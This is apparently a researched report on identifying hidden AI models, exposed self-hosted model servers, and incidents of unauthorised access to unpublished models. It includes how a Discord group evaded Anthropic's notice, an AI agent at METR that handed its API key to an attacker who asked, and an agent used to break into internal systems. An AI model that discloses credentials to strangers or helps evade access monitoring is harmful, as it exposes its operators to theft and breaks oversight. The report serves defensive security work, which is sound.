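People who try to find a hidden model by guessing look for it under its own name, but its developer may also run it under a different name. The developer might test a new model on ordinary customers who request the old one, or enter it anonymously on a public leaderboard. Researchers have built tests that identify a model from its output, mainly to catch resellers who charge for an expensive model but run a cheap one.

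Asking a model for its name is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that SOLAR-10.7B identified itself as GPT-3 and Phi-3-mini as GPT-4. These mistakes usually happen because developers train on text from other companies' models. A provider can also put a false name in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message.

LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini and colleagues, sends a model eight queries that different models tend to answer differently, including harmful requests, sentences that mix languages and questions about the model's origin. A small neural network compares the replies with those of 42 known models. The researchers varied the system prompts and the randomness of the answers to imitate real products, and tested LLMmap only on settings not used in its training. It identified the right model 95.3% of the time, and about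 90% of the time with only three queries.

Later tests need much shorter answers. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used requests such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models give the same few answers, but each has some unusual ones that it repeats. Parikh recorded the answers of 94 models and scored each model as a candidate for a new set of answers:

score = sum of log [(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)]

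Here *n* is how many times the candidate gave this answer before, *N* is how many of its answers to the question are on record, and *V* is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. If *N* is 8, *V* is 20, and "petrichor" was model A's answer five times but never model B's, the fractions are 5.1/10 and 0.1/10, so one new "petrichor" makes A 51 times as likely as B. The test picked the right model 92.5% of the time with forty answers and 54.5% with ten. Accuracy fell by 6 to 16 percentage points when a system prompt preceded the questions.

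*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) collected one-word answers, such as random numbers and favourite colours, in four languages. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) asked for coin flips and random digits, because models are predictably bad at being random. *KBF* (2026) tests numerical facts that a model only just remembers.

Other methods check whether two sets of answers come from the same model, without naming it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from an endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model. They measured whether answers differed more between the two sets than within each. Eleven of the 31 commercial endpoints they tested gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta released. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for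 the claimed model, to detect endpoints that swap the model on only some requests.

| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | 8 crafted questions | 95.3% correct among 42 models |
| Gao and colleagues | About 10 answers to each prompt | Detected altered models 77.4% of the time (median) |
| *KBF* | Numerical facts | Caught all 155 substitutions, with no false alarms |
| Bruckner | About 120 one-word requests | 10.6% error rate when checking a claimed identity |
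| Zhang and colleagues | Random digits and strings | Caught a swap on 30% of requests 85% of the time, for pairs of models that differ enough |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 requests | Caught a swap on 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings |
| Parikh | 40 one-word questions | 92.5% correct among 94 models |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. All the tests are cheap. Parikh checked 96 endpoints for $7.20, and one *API-TAIL* audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges.

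### An unpublished model under another name

All of these tests need something to compare the answers with, and outsiders usually have no sample from an unpublished model. The rank-based uniformity test, described in *DiFR* (2025), typically needs a hundred answers per prompt, along with their probabilities, from a copy of the model on the tester's own machine, so nobody outside the developer could run it on an unpublished model.

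Parikh's method assigns an unfamiliar model to its nearest relative, so it would probably identify Alder-3 as Alder-2. Such a match would suggest who made an anonymous model, though Bruckner's test identified the right family only 59.5% of the time. Once the developer publishes the model, anyone who saved the anonymous answers can compare them with the published version's answers.

LLMmap can also flag a model as one it has never seen, with an accuracy of just over 82%. That is too low for a wide search. Suppose someone checks 50 endpoints, one of which runs an unknown model, and the tool is right 82% of the time for both known and unknown models. It would raise about nine false alarms, and only about one alarm in twelve would be genuine.

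An unlisted model served under a published name is easier to notice, because outsiders can compare today's answers with last month's. Gao and colleagues propose using their test for this comparison. The test detected further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even after a single pass. But differences in answers have many innocent causes. Zhang and colleagues could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because the providers ran it on different software or with less precise numbers.

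Billed token counts can sometimes identify the model behind an endpoint, because models split text into tokens differently. Parikh tested an endpoint advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers suggested it was Google's Gemma 4. For three test messages, the provider charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, which exactly matched Gemma 4's counts, while Maverick's other providers charged for 15, 40 and 21. The provider insisted that it was running Meta's model, but by 20 October 2026 the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter, the marketplace that listed it. Billed token counts could also reveal an unpublished model if it splits text in a new way.

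Parikh also found a case that resembles a developer testing a new model under an old name. Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 gave answers that most resembled those of a later release, Mistral Small 2603. Both models split text into tokens in the same way, so the billed token counts could not distinguish them, and on another day the answers most resembled a third Mistral model. Mistral may have been running the newer model, or Mistral Small 3.2 with a short hidden prompt. Parikh left the question open, even though both releases were public and he had samples of each. An outsider trying to prove that a secret successor was running would have less evidence.

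Developers could try to disguise a model's answers, though this would make the product somewhat worse. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced replies that mentioned the model's maker or refused a harmful request, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half, but it recovered when they used other questions. A gate that checks which model will actually run is better protection.

### What a leaked name is worth

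A model's name can reveal release plans. A rival that discovers "alder-mini-4-2027-01-20" learns that a small fourth-generation model exists and roughly when it may launch, and could bring forward its own announcement. Criminals who know the name no longer have to search thousands of candidates. They can try it on older versions of the interface, on cloud platforms and with stolen keys. They can also look for the partners who are testing the model and try to trick their staff.

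This harm is arguably small. Many names become public within weeks anyway, and some never become products. A similar flaw in the web software Piccolo let strangers discover valid usernames. Its entry in GCVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes the impact as "minor" because an attacker needs other weaknesses to get anything more than a list of users.

Usernames are probably more useful to an attacker than model names, because people choose weak passwords and an attacker can try common ones against each username. A model name has no password of its own, so if the server checks permission on every request, an outsider who knows the name gains little beyond knowing that the model exists.

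## Internet scans of self-hosted model servers

Many organisations run their own model servers, often without checking whether users have permission to access them. A clinic or a software firm can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama and run it on an office machine or a rented one. This keeps its documents away from a model provider and avoids paying for each request. Two common programs for turning a machine into a model endpoint are Ollama, which is simple enough for a laptop, and vLLM, which is built to serve many requests at once.

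Ollama normally accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. An owner who wants to share it with colleagues sets OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, and Ollama then accepts requests from every network the machine is connected to. An office firewall limits those requests to colleagues, but on a rented server with a public address and no firewall, they can come from anyone on the internet. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who can reach the server can use it. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) points out that Ollama's own documentation gives the 0.0.0.0 setting for shared use, so owners can expose a server by following the instructions.

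Anyone who can reach the server can list its models with a single web request. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a reply from a server with two models, one of them called "llama3.1-uncensored". For each model, the reply gives the name, file size, time of last change, model family, number of parameters and a digest (a long code that identifies the exact version). Private models appear in the same list, so a name like "clinic-discharge-letters-v3" would reveal what its owner had trained it to do. Another call returns a model's prompt template. With llama.cpp, a similar program, the list can also include the model file's location on disk.

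### How a scan works

Researchers usually start with an index such as Shodan, Censys or FOFA, whose operators keep contacting internet addresses and recording the replies. Ollama is easy to recognise because it normally uses port 11434 (a numbered channel on the machine) and responds to requests with "Ollama is running". A match shows that something at the address once replied like Ollama. The machine may have gone offline since, or it may be a honeypot, a decoy that security researchers run to record attacks.

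The next step is the listing call. If it returns model names, strangers can see what the owner has installed. The models may not work, and their names may be misleading because whoever creates a model on an Ollama server can call it anything.

Some researchers then send a harmless prompt. Cisco sent a simple sum and checked the answer. A sensible answer is the best evidence that a stranger can use the model, but a good decoy can also give one. For *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis built a honeypot that lists models it doesn't have and does basic arithmetic without a model, so it would probably pass Cisco's test.

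A missing response is even weaker evidence, because the server may be protected, overloaded or slow. Elzer and colleagues imitated the delays of real Ollama servers to make their decoy convincing, adding more than 50 seconds whenever a visitor requested a model that was not yet in memory. A scanner that times out after ten seconds would record such a server as unresponsive.

### What Intruder found

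Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes a 2026 scan by the security company Intruder. Intruder searched public logs of website encryption certificates for names that suggest AI, such as those beginning "ai." or "llm.". It found just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services, including more than 5,200 Ollama servers. Intruder sent "Hello" to the servers that listed a model, and 1,652 of them (31%) answered without requiring a password.

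The other 69% may also have been unprotected. They had listed a model for an unknown caller, so at least their listing call was open. Many may have failed to answer for technical reasons.

The difference between Cisco's 18% from September 2025 and Intruder's 31% doesn't support Marr's conclusion that the problem is growing, because the two scans measured different sets of servers. Cisco divided by all the Ollama servers it found, most of which had no model running, while Intruder divided only by servers that listed a model. Intruder's servers also had names and certificates, so their owners had probably set them up for regular use.

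Intruder also found 518 models that were really connections to commercial models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Ollama can pass requests on to a model in the cloud, and a stranger who uses such a connection spends the owner's money. One server can offer several models, so fewer than 518 servers may be involved. Intruder did not report how many of the 518 models answered.

### Why the totals differ

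Published totals for exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to more than 300,000. Much of the difference comes from how long the researchers counted. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, recorded 175,108 different hosts over 293 days, but 36% of them appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 produced most of the sightings. More than half of the hosts were on the networks of telecom companies, which often give home customers new IP addresses, so the study may have counted some machines more than once. Elzer and colleagues cite another research team's similar total of 152,137 over 362 days.

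Other totals are high because they include machines that never gave a useful reply. In April 2025, Hou and colleagues found 155,423 candidate Ollama servers in FOFA's index. When they contacted them all, 14.7% gave a real response to at least one call, 4.5% (7,001) listed their models, and 0.19% (300) answered a chat request. Of the 6,077 candidate vLLM servers they found, 19 responded.

An earlier version of the same work, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), reported that 75% of 384 sampled Ollama servers listed their models. The researchers later noticed that many replies were identical templates with no real content, and the figure in the full scan was 4.5%.

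Decoys also inflate the totals. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025, over half of them on one Amazon network. More than 70% of the hosts on that network ran 49 or more services, while no host at the German company Hetzner ran more than 26. Real servers seldom run so many services, so Censys removed every host with more than 45, which left about 10,600. Censys sent two test prompts to these hosts, and 1,500 answered at least one.

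Cisco's total is the lowest because it depended on what Shodan had indexed and recognised at the time. In April 2026, Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated Cisco's query and got over 25,000 results, compared with Cisco's 1,139. The author attributes only part of this 22-fold rise to better indexing, but indexing probably explains most of it, because Censys had already found 21,100 hosts in the month of Cisco's scan.

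ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) repeats the highest estimate, which comes from the security company Cyera. In the same month, longform.social compared Shodan with Censys and estimated 25,000 to 30,000 instances. Cyera's figure is so much higher that it is hard to accept as a count of servers open at one time.

| Source | When | What it counted | Total | Further checks |
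|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Candidates in FOFA's index | 155,423 | 7,001 listed models; 300 answered a chat request |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 | About 23,000 in a persistent core |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Hosts in Shodan's index | 1,139 | 214 answered a prompt |
| Censys | September 2025 | Hosts seen on one day | 21,100 | 10,600 without likely decoys; 1,500 answered |
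| Marr | 2026 | Hosts with AI-related names | Over 5,200 | 1,652 answered |
| Insecure Stack | April 2026 | Hosts in Shodan's index | Over 25,000 | 8–12% of 254 European hosts had a model in memory |
| longform.social | May 2026 | Shodan and Censys compared | 25,000–30,000 | None |
| Elzer and colleagues | By September 2026 | Hosts in Shodan's index | Nearly 20,000 | None |

Except for Cisco's, the counts of servers open at one time agree fairly well. Between 10,000 and 30,000 Ollama servers are probably reachable on a given day, and at least 1,500 of them answer prompts from strangers.

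### What strangers do with an open server

The most common harm is probably stolen computing time, with the owner paying for electricity and hardware that a stranger uses. The Hacker News (2026) reported on a criminal service that scanned for Ollama, vLLM and similar servers without passwords, tested the quality of their answers and sold access at a discount. The first two steps, scanning and testing, are much the same as a researcher's scan. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes a campaign that also resembles one, in which attackers put simple questions, such as how many states the United States has, to more than 73 AI endpoints to learn which models were exposed.

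Four decoy servers run by Elzer and colleagues received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses over 84 days in the summer of 2026. Of these requests, 79% were queries about which models or which version of Ollama the server had. Some of these queries came from legitimate scanners such as Shodan. But 45 addresses also sent 3,832 requests to download models onto the decoys, and 501 of those requests named models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. A server can therefore be useful to a criminal whatever models its owner has installed. In another 172 requests, visitors told the model to pretend to be a stronger one, such as GLM-5.2. Perhaps they were reselling a cheap model's answers as those of an expensive one, the fraud that identification tests are meant to catch.

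Owners of private models can lose the models themselves as well as computing time. Ollama has a "push" call that uploads a model to another server, and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) warns that an outsider can use the download and upload calls to steal the parameters of a privately fine-tuned model. A thief who has the parameters doesn't need to copy the model through its answers. The theft may be possible on only a few servers, since the push call responded on just 299 of the 155,423 candidate servers that Hou and colleagues contacted.

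Outsiders can also change a model. Insecure Stack confirmed on its own server that a single request without a password can delete a model. The same open interface lets a caller create a model with any system prompt, so an attacker could replace a company's model with one that has the same name but gives employees bad advice.

Connected tools can extend the damage to other systems. A model with tools can use a program to read a file or search a database. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of hosts advertised this ability, but the label describes what the model can do, not whether the owner has connected any tools. Intruder found more direct evidence in Flowise, a program for building AI agents. Of more than 2,650 exposed Flowise servers, 92 let strangers see the agents' workflows. One of these belonged to a chatbot company and showed a list of saved credentials. Flowise hid the passwords themselves,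 but Marr notes that an attacker could have used the tools that relied on them.

### Whether the exposed models are secret

Anybody can download most of the models on open servers, so a stranger who lists or copies them learns little. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every measure it used. The most common models in Insecure Stack's European sample were small and public. None of the scans reports an unpublished model from a large AI developer.

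This objection is right about the typical server, but the statistics behind it can't show how many private models there are. If a clinic trains Llama further on its own letters, a count by model family would still include the result among the public models. Cisco found that most of the rarest model names seemed to belong to self-trained or customised models, and some names were enough to identify the owner. LeakIX also reports privately fine-tuned models among the 12,269 open servers it found in February 2026. Neither gives a number for private models, and no other scan described here counted them.

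Test prompts can't reliably show whether a server runs an unpublished model. Intruder sent "Hello" and got replies from what seemed to be a health adviser and an assistant for managing cloud servers, but a public model with a few lines of instructions could have produced both. It would be better to compare the digests from listing calls with those of models in public libraries. Even then, the count of unmatched digests would be only an upper limit on the number of unpublished models, since an owner who merely adds instructions to a public model probably gets a new digest too.

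Even if only a small share of open servers held private models, the exposure could matter to their owners. At 1%, 25,000 open servers would include 250 with a private model.

### Settings that supply a gate

Ollama has no publication gate because it does not record a model's status or permitted callers, and it does not authenticate callers. LeakIX traces requests for a login feature back to October 2023. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code for password protection. Ollama's founder turned it down, saying that organisations authenticate people in different ways and that Ollama should concentrate on running models. He suggested that users put a proxy in front of Ollama instead.

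A proxy works, but many owners never install one. LeakIX compares Ollama with MongoDB, a database program that once shipped without a password. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and MongoDB's developers later changed the defaults. Intruder's scan suggests that built-in logins help. It found more than 12,000 exposed servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface with its own login system, and only 24 lacked authentication.

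For someone who uses a model only on their own machine, the safest setting is Ollama's default, OLLAMA_HOST=127.0.0.1, which refuses all outside connections. To share the model with colleagues, the owner can set Ollama to listen only on the machine's address in a virtual private network, which admits only approved devices. If the server has to accept connections from the open internet, a firewall can limit access to Ollama's default port, 11434, to known addresses. Moving Ollama to another port gives little protection, because Censys scans all 65,535 ports and found more than a quarter of Ollama servers on ports other than the default.

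To give remote users access, the owner can run a reverse proxy, a program such as nginx or Caddy that receives each request and passes it on only if it carries a valid key. Ollama should stay on the local setting so that nobody can bypass the proxy. The proxy should also log requests, because Ollama doesn't by default.

Requiring a key still gives anyone with a key access to every model. Suppose a clinic runs a public Llama model for all staff and a version trained on patient records for three doctors. Its proxy would need a separate key for the doctors and, like a commercial provider, would have to check permissions both when it lists models and on every request.

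The clinic would have to restrict two calls that list models, because Ollama has its own at "/api/tags" and another at "/v1/models" that imitates OpenAI's. The decoys run by Elzer and colleagues received 102,795 requests to the first and 60,949 to the second. The simplest rule is to block everything except the few calls that staff need, which also keeps outsiders from deleting, replacing or uploading models. The clinic can then test the rule by making both listing calls from a phone that isn't on its network.

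## Incident reports: leaked keys and a guessed address

Large AI developers, unlike most owners of Ollama servers, require a key to use their models. Outsiders have still reached these developers' unpublished models, mostly by using a key or account that the developer had approved for someone else. In those cases, the damage depended largely on how many models one key gave access to and how long it kept working.

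### Two leaked xAI keys

On 2 March 2025, an automated scan by GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, found an API key for xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in public code on GitHub. A member of xAI's technical staff had accidentally uploaded it in an .env file, which stores a program's private settings. GitGuardian's system emailed the staff member, and the email was one of hundreds it sent on or around that day. Nobody at GitGuardian looked further, although the recipient's address ended in x.ai.

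Nearly two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys found the key independently and wrote about it on LinkedIn. The key still worked on 30 April. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025), it gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. Judging by their names, these included an unreleased model (grok-2.5V), a research version (research-grok-2p5v-1018), an internal tool (tweet-rejector) and a model made for Elon Musk's rocket company (grok-spacex-2024-11-04).

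Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian thought that xAI had trained some of these models on data from SpaceX and Tesla, but GitGuardian admits that it can only speculate about the training data. It deliberately stopped investigating because querying the models might have revealed the companies' secrets.

GitGuardian then spent several hours looking for someone to tell, because xAI's website lacked security.txt, the standard file for a company's security contact. It wrote to xAI at 11 a.m. on 30 April. Twelve hours later xAI asked it to resubmit the report through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Within a few more hours the repository had disappeared from GitHub and the key had stopped working. Neither GitGuardian nor KrebsOnSecurity could say whether anyone else had used the key during those 59 days, and xAI did not answer KrebsOnSecurity's questions.

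Ten weeks later another xAI key appeared on GitHub. Krebs reports in *DOGE Denizen Marko Elez Leaked API Key for xAI* that Elez uploaded it on 13 July 2025 in a script called "agent.py". Elez worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government's cost-cutting office, and had earlier worked for several of Musk's companies. Caturegli counted at least 52 models that the key could reach, the newest created four days before the leak. Krebs does not say how many of the 52 were unpublished, or whether Caturegli got answers from them or only saw their names listed.

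The repository disappeared soon after Caturegli emailed Elez, but the key still worked when Krebs published his article the next day. Removing a file does not disable a key that somebody has already copied, so the developer has to revoke the key.

In May, Krebs's site described the person responsible for the first leak as a member of xAI's technical staff, but in July he called that person another DOGE employee. The x.ai email address that GitGuardian found fits the May account better.

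Ordinary precautions would have helped xAI. If its keys had expired after 30 days, the first one would have stopped working by 1 April at the latest, roughly halving the exposure. A key limited to the models that one employee needed might have exposed two or three models instead of 60, since few jobs are likely to require both a tweet filter and a SpaceX model.

Both leaked keys had permission to use unpublished models, so a publication gate that checks only the caller's permission would not have prevented that access. A stricter gate would have prevented it by serving only published models through the public interface, even to staff, who would use unpublished models through a separate address inside the company's network. GitGuardian found that the account behind the first key could use the x.ai API for both public and unpublished models. Under the stricter rule, a stranger with that key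 could have used the public Groks for free, but not the unpublished models. Employees working from home would have to connect to the company's network to use unpublished models, which seems a minor inconvenience.

### How strangers reached Claude Mythos

The stricter rule is harder to apply to a preview because partners work outside the developer's network. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Mythos in April 2026.

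News of the model had already leaked by then. In March, Fortune (2026) told Anthropic that anyone could search a store of its unpublished web pages, which contained a draft announcement of Mythos. Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up its content management system and closed the store to public searches. The leak revealed the model's name and some of its abilities, but gave nobody a way to use it.

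On 7 April Anthropic announced a restricted preview of its Mythos model for about 50 organisations, which were to use it to find and fix software flaws. A handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documentation it had seen. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration of the model.

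Slashdot, a technology news site, reprinted a long extract under the same headline. The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other websites. Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models and meant no harm. The group had asked Mythos to build simple websites and avoided questions about cybersecurity so that Anthropic would not notice.

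Many headlines reduced this to guessing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes the group as having got in by guessing the model's web address, though it also mentions a contractor. But a guess can only tell someone where to send a request, and the server still has to accept it. Bloomberg's account has four ingredients, of which two helped the group find the model:

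- **Known address formats.** The group knew how Anthropic had written the addresses of its other models and made what Bloomberg's source called an educated guess about this one.
- **The Mercor breach.** Some of that knowledge came from data stolen from Mercor, a startup that works with AI developers on training models. A forum post by Tymoteusz quotes a version of Bloomberg's text in which the breach revealed "formatting details". No account claims that the stolen data contained the address of Mythos or a key to it.
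- **A contractor's access.** One member of the group had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software, because of contract work evaluating the models for another company. Bloomberg withheld that company's name.
- **A vendor environment.** This is where the access took place, according to Anthropic, which told Reuters (2026) and others that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

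The permission therefore came from the contractor and worked on the vendor's systems. None of the reports establishes that Mercor was the vendor or the contractor's client.

The Mercor breach also involved a supplier. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, intruders entered Mercor's systems through a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets software call many companies' models in the same way. They allegedly took about four terabytes of data, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor. The Discord group used data from the theft but apparently had no part in it.

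### Where the accounts conflict

Almost everything published about the Mythos case goes back to Bloomberg's article, so a detail isn't more reliable because many websites repeat it. The accounts also differ on how the group got permission, and each version implies that a different check was missing.

| Account | How the group got permission | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in Slashdot's extract | A member had access from contract work evaluating Anthropic's models | Permission for each model separately, if the contract did not cover Mythos |
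| Hackread | The group exploited shared accounts and API keys of vendors that do security testing | A separate, short-lived key for each person |
| Tom's Hardware | A contractor's worker got in and opened the model to colleagues | Logins tied to one person and one device |
| Shane Fry, quoted by Underhill | The group just changed a model name | An authorisation check on the model named in each request |

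Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* mentions the shared keys and attributes this detail to Bloomberg, but Slashdot's extract does not mention them. In *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, gave Underhill (2026) the simplest version of events, which he qualified with "reportedly" and for which he cited no source. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* adds that the group tried several other ways in before gaining access through the vendor.

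For a publication gate, the most important question is whether the contractor's permission covered Mythos. If it did, even a perfect gate would have accepted the request, and the fault was that the contractor shared the access. If it covered only other models, some server failed to check which model the contractor was allowed to use, which is the same mistake as hiding a model's name while accepting any valid key.

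The second possibility seems more likely, because Anthropic would normally have given a tester assigned to Mythos its address, leaving no need to guess. The group's claim to have reached "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models" also suggests overly broad permissions, but nobody has confirmed the claim, and Anthropic has not described the permissions involved. The company said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of access beyond the vendor's environment. It does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

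### What the preview's controls could have caught

Expiring keys would have helped less here than at xAI. The group got in on the first day, so only credentials that expired within hours would have made much difference, and the contractor might have renewed them.

Better records at the vendor would probably have worked sooner. As with resellers, a developer can't tell users apart if all their requests arrive under one key, so the vendor needs to record who made each request, to which model and when, and pass that record to the developer. Anthropic could then have set an alert for the first request to Mythos from anyone outside the preview. Building harmless websites would not have avoided this alert, because it doesn't depend on what the person asks.

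Security specialists at the advisory firm IANS made similar points in *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Summer Fowler recommended short-lived credentials, separation between vendors, and logs that show which model someone used. Jake Williams took the lack of detection as a sign that Anthropic was holding Mythos back more because it lacked computing capacity than for safety. One failure is weak evidence for that, since Anthropic has not said when it first noticed the group, and a company can sincerely consider a model dangerous and still guard it badly.

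A more modest explanation came from David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*. Lindner estimated that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and said that a leak "was bound to happen". Some invented numbers show why. With 50 organisations, 40 users in each, and a one-in-1,000 chance that any given user shares or loses their access, the chance of at least one leak is

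1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

if the users' mistakes are independent. In June 2026 Anthropic admitted another 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). At 40 users each, a leak becomes practically certain. Even if each user were ten times more careful, the chance would still be about 55%. Better screening of partners therefore can't replace checks that limit what one leaked account opens.

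### A theft that reached only public models

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, holds keys to several developers' models, including some unpublished ones. Thieves stole one of these keys in March 2026, and METR (2026) describes the incident in unusual detail.

One of METR's researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server, behind a Google login. The researcher had built the program largely with AI, and a fault in it silently switched the login off. For several days, anyone on the internet could use the agents. An attacker asked one of them for its API key, and the agent gave it. METR suspects that the attacker found the server by looking through newly registered websites with AI-related names. Intruder's researchers looked for servers the same way.

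The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of model usage, all of it on public models. METR keeps separate keys for unpublished models, for models without their usual safeguards, and for access to a model's hidden reasoning, and the researcher had none of these keys.

The narrow key worked as intended, but it didn't help METR notice the theft. METR often runs very large tests, and its staff were used to odd error messages about exceeding limits. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so no alarming bill arrived. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on the key. It has since added spending alerts where providers allow them, and it now monitors its keys for unusual use.

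In May a second group of attackers, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to the most advanced models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally put a database search tool online with a bug that could expose unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only answers from public models, but somebody had included answers from private ones by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR's logs contained no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

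The database mistake matters because a developer's gate controls only requests to the model. Once a tester stores an unpublished model's answers, only the tester's own security protects those answers.

### Other incidents in 2026

Miller (2026), in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, reports that in April the model menu in OpenAI's Codex briefly offered some paying users GPT-5.5 before its release. The menu also showed "oai-2.1", "arcanine" and several versions of "glacier-alpha". Some developers tested GPT-5.5 before the entries vanished. Miller writes for an investment site and names no source for the incident, so the details deserve some caution.

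If the account is right, an internal menu went live and the server accepted at least some of the requests that followed, without anyone stealing a key or guessing anything. A permission check on each request would have refused them.

Later in the year, criminals attacked LiteLLM, software that connects companies to models. In May, its developers had accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of their internal tools. They removed the file but never revoked the key, the same omission as in Elez's case. In October, an attacker used the key to take control of the project's code and then released a version of LiteLLM that stole passwords, as Martin (2026) recounts in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. This attack was separate from the one that led to the Mercor breach.

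The harmful version was online for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models each could reach. Making keys expire after 30 days gives almost no protection against an attack that fast. The victims' best protection was having logins with access to few models.

The same month, an intruder used a key from an inactive account to enter test workspaces at Comet, whose product Opik helps companies test their AI software. The account had no administrator rights, but a flaw in Opik let the intruder collect 29 keys to AI providers' services, according to *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026). Cancelling the key when the account became inactive would have kept the intruder from using it. One of the AI providers noticed the unusual activity and told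 Comet, which suggests that AI providers can watch for stolen keys even when their customers don't.

Anthropic's monitoring also worked better in October than it apparently had in April. Researchers at a company called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours and saw some sales, personnel and IT data, including internal messages. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and closed the access the same day. The researchers did not reach model weights or customers' conversations. But internal messages can contain model names and addresses, the kind of detail that helped the Discord group find Mythos.

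### How the incidents came to light

| Incident | How long the access or key lasted | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| First xAI key | At least 59 days | An outside researcher, on LinkedIn |
| Second xAI key | At least one day | GitGuardian and the same researcher |
| Claude Mythos | At least two weeks | A person who spoke to Bloomberg |
| METR's key | Three weeks | METR's staff |
| Codex menu | Briefly | Users who saw the names |
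| LiteLLM's key | About five months | LiteLLM, after the attack |
| Comet's keys | Up to three days | An AI provider |

The developer was not the first to tell the public about the exposure in any of the four cases involving unpublished models. Each time, someone outside the company had a reason to talk about it. Researchers build their reputations on such finds, and the Discord group was evidently proud enough of its access to demonstrate it to a journalist. A rival company or an intelligence service would have kept quiet. If a stranger had found xAI's key in March and asked the SpaceX model only a few questions a day, xAI might never have found out.

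This skews the apparent causes as well as the number of cases. Keys leaked on GitHub appear so often in the reports partly because GitGuardian and others constantly search GitHub. Nobody can scan the laptops of a developer's contractors in the same way, so keys stolen from those laptops are much less likely to make the news.

Almost any estimate of the total is possible because the number of unreported cases is unknown. The four known intrusions into unpublished models imply about eight in total if outsiders learn of half of them, and about 200 if outsiders learn of one in fifty. Lindner made the strongest claim, that if a random Discord group could reach Mythos, China must already have breached it. None of the reports offers evidence of such a breach, but Anthropic's public statements don't rule it out.

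## What answers reveal about parameters: the mathematics and its test on live services

The group that reached Mythos only wanted to use the model, but a customer with an ordinary account can sometimes calculate some of a model's parameters from its answers. Each number an interface returns gives the customer an equation that the parameters must satisfy, and enough equations can determine some of the parameters. Developers have considerable control over this because they choose which numbers the interface returns.

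### Solving for a simple model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with logistic regression, a formula that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With one input *x* it has two parameters, *w* and *b*:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*wx* + *b*))

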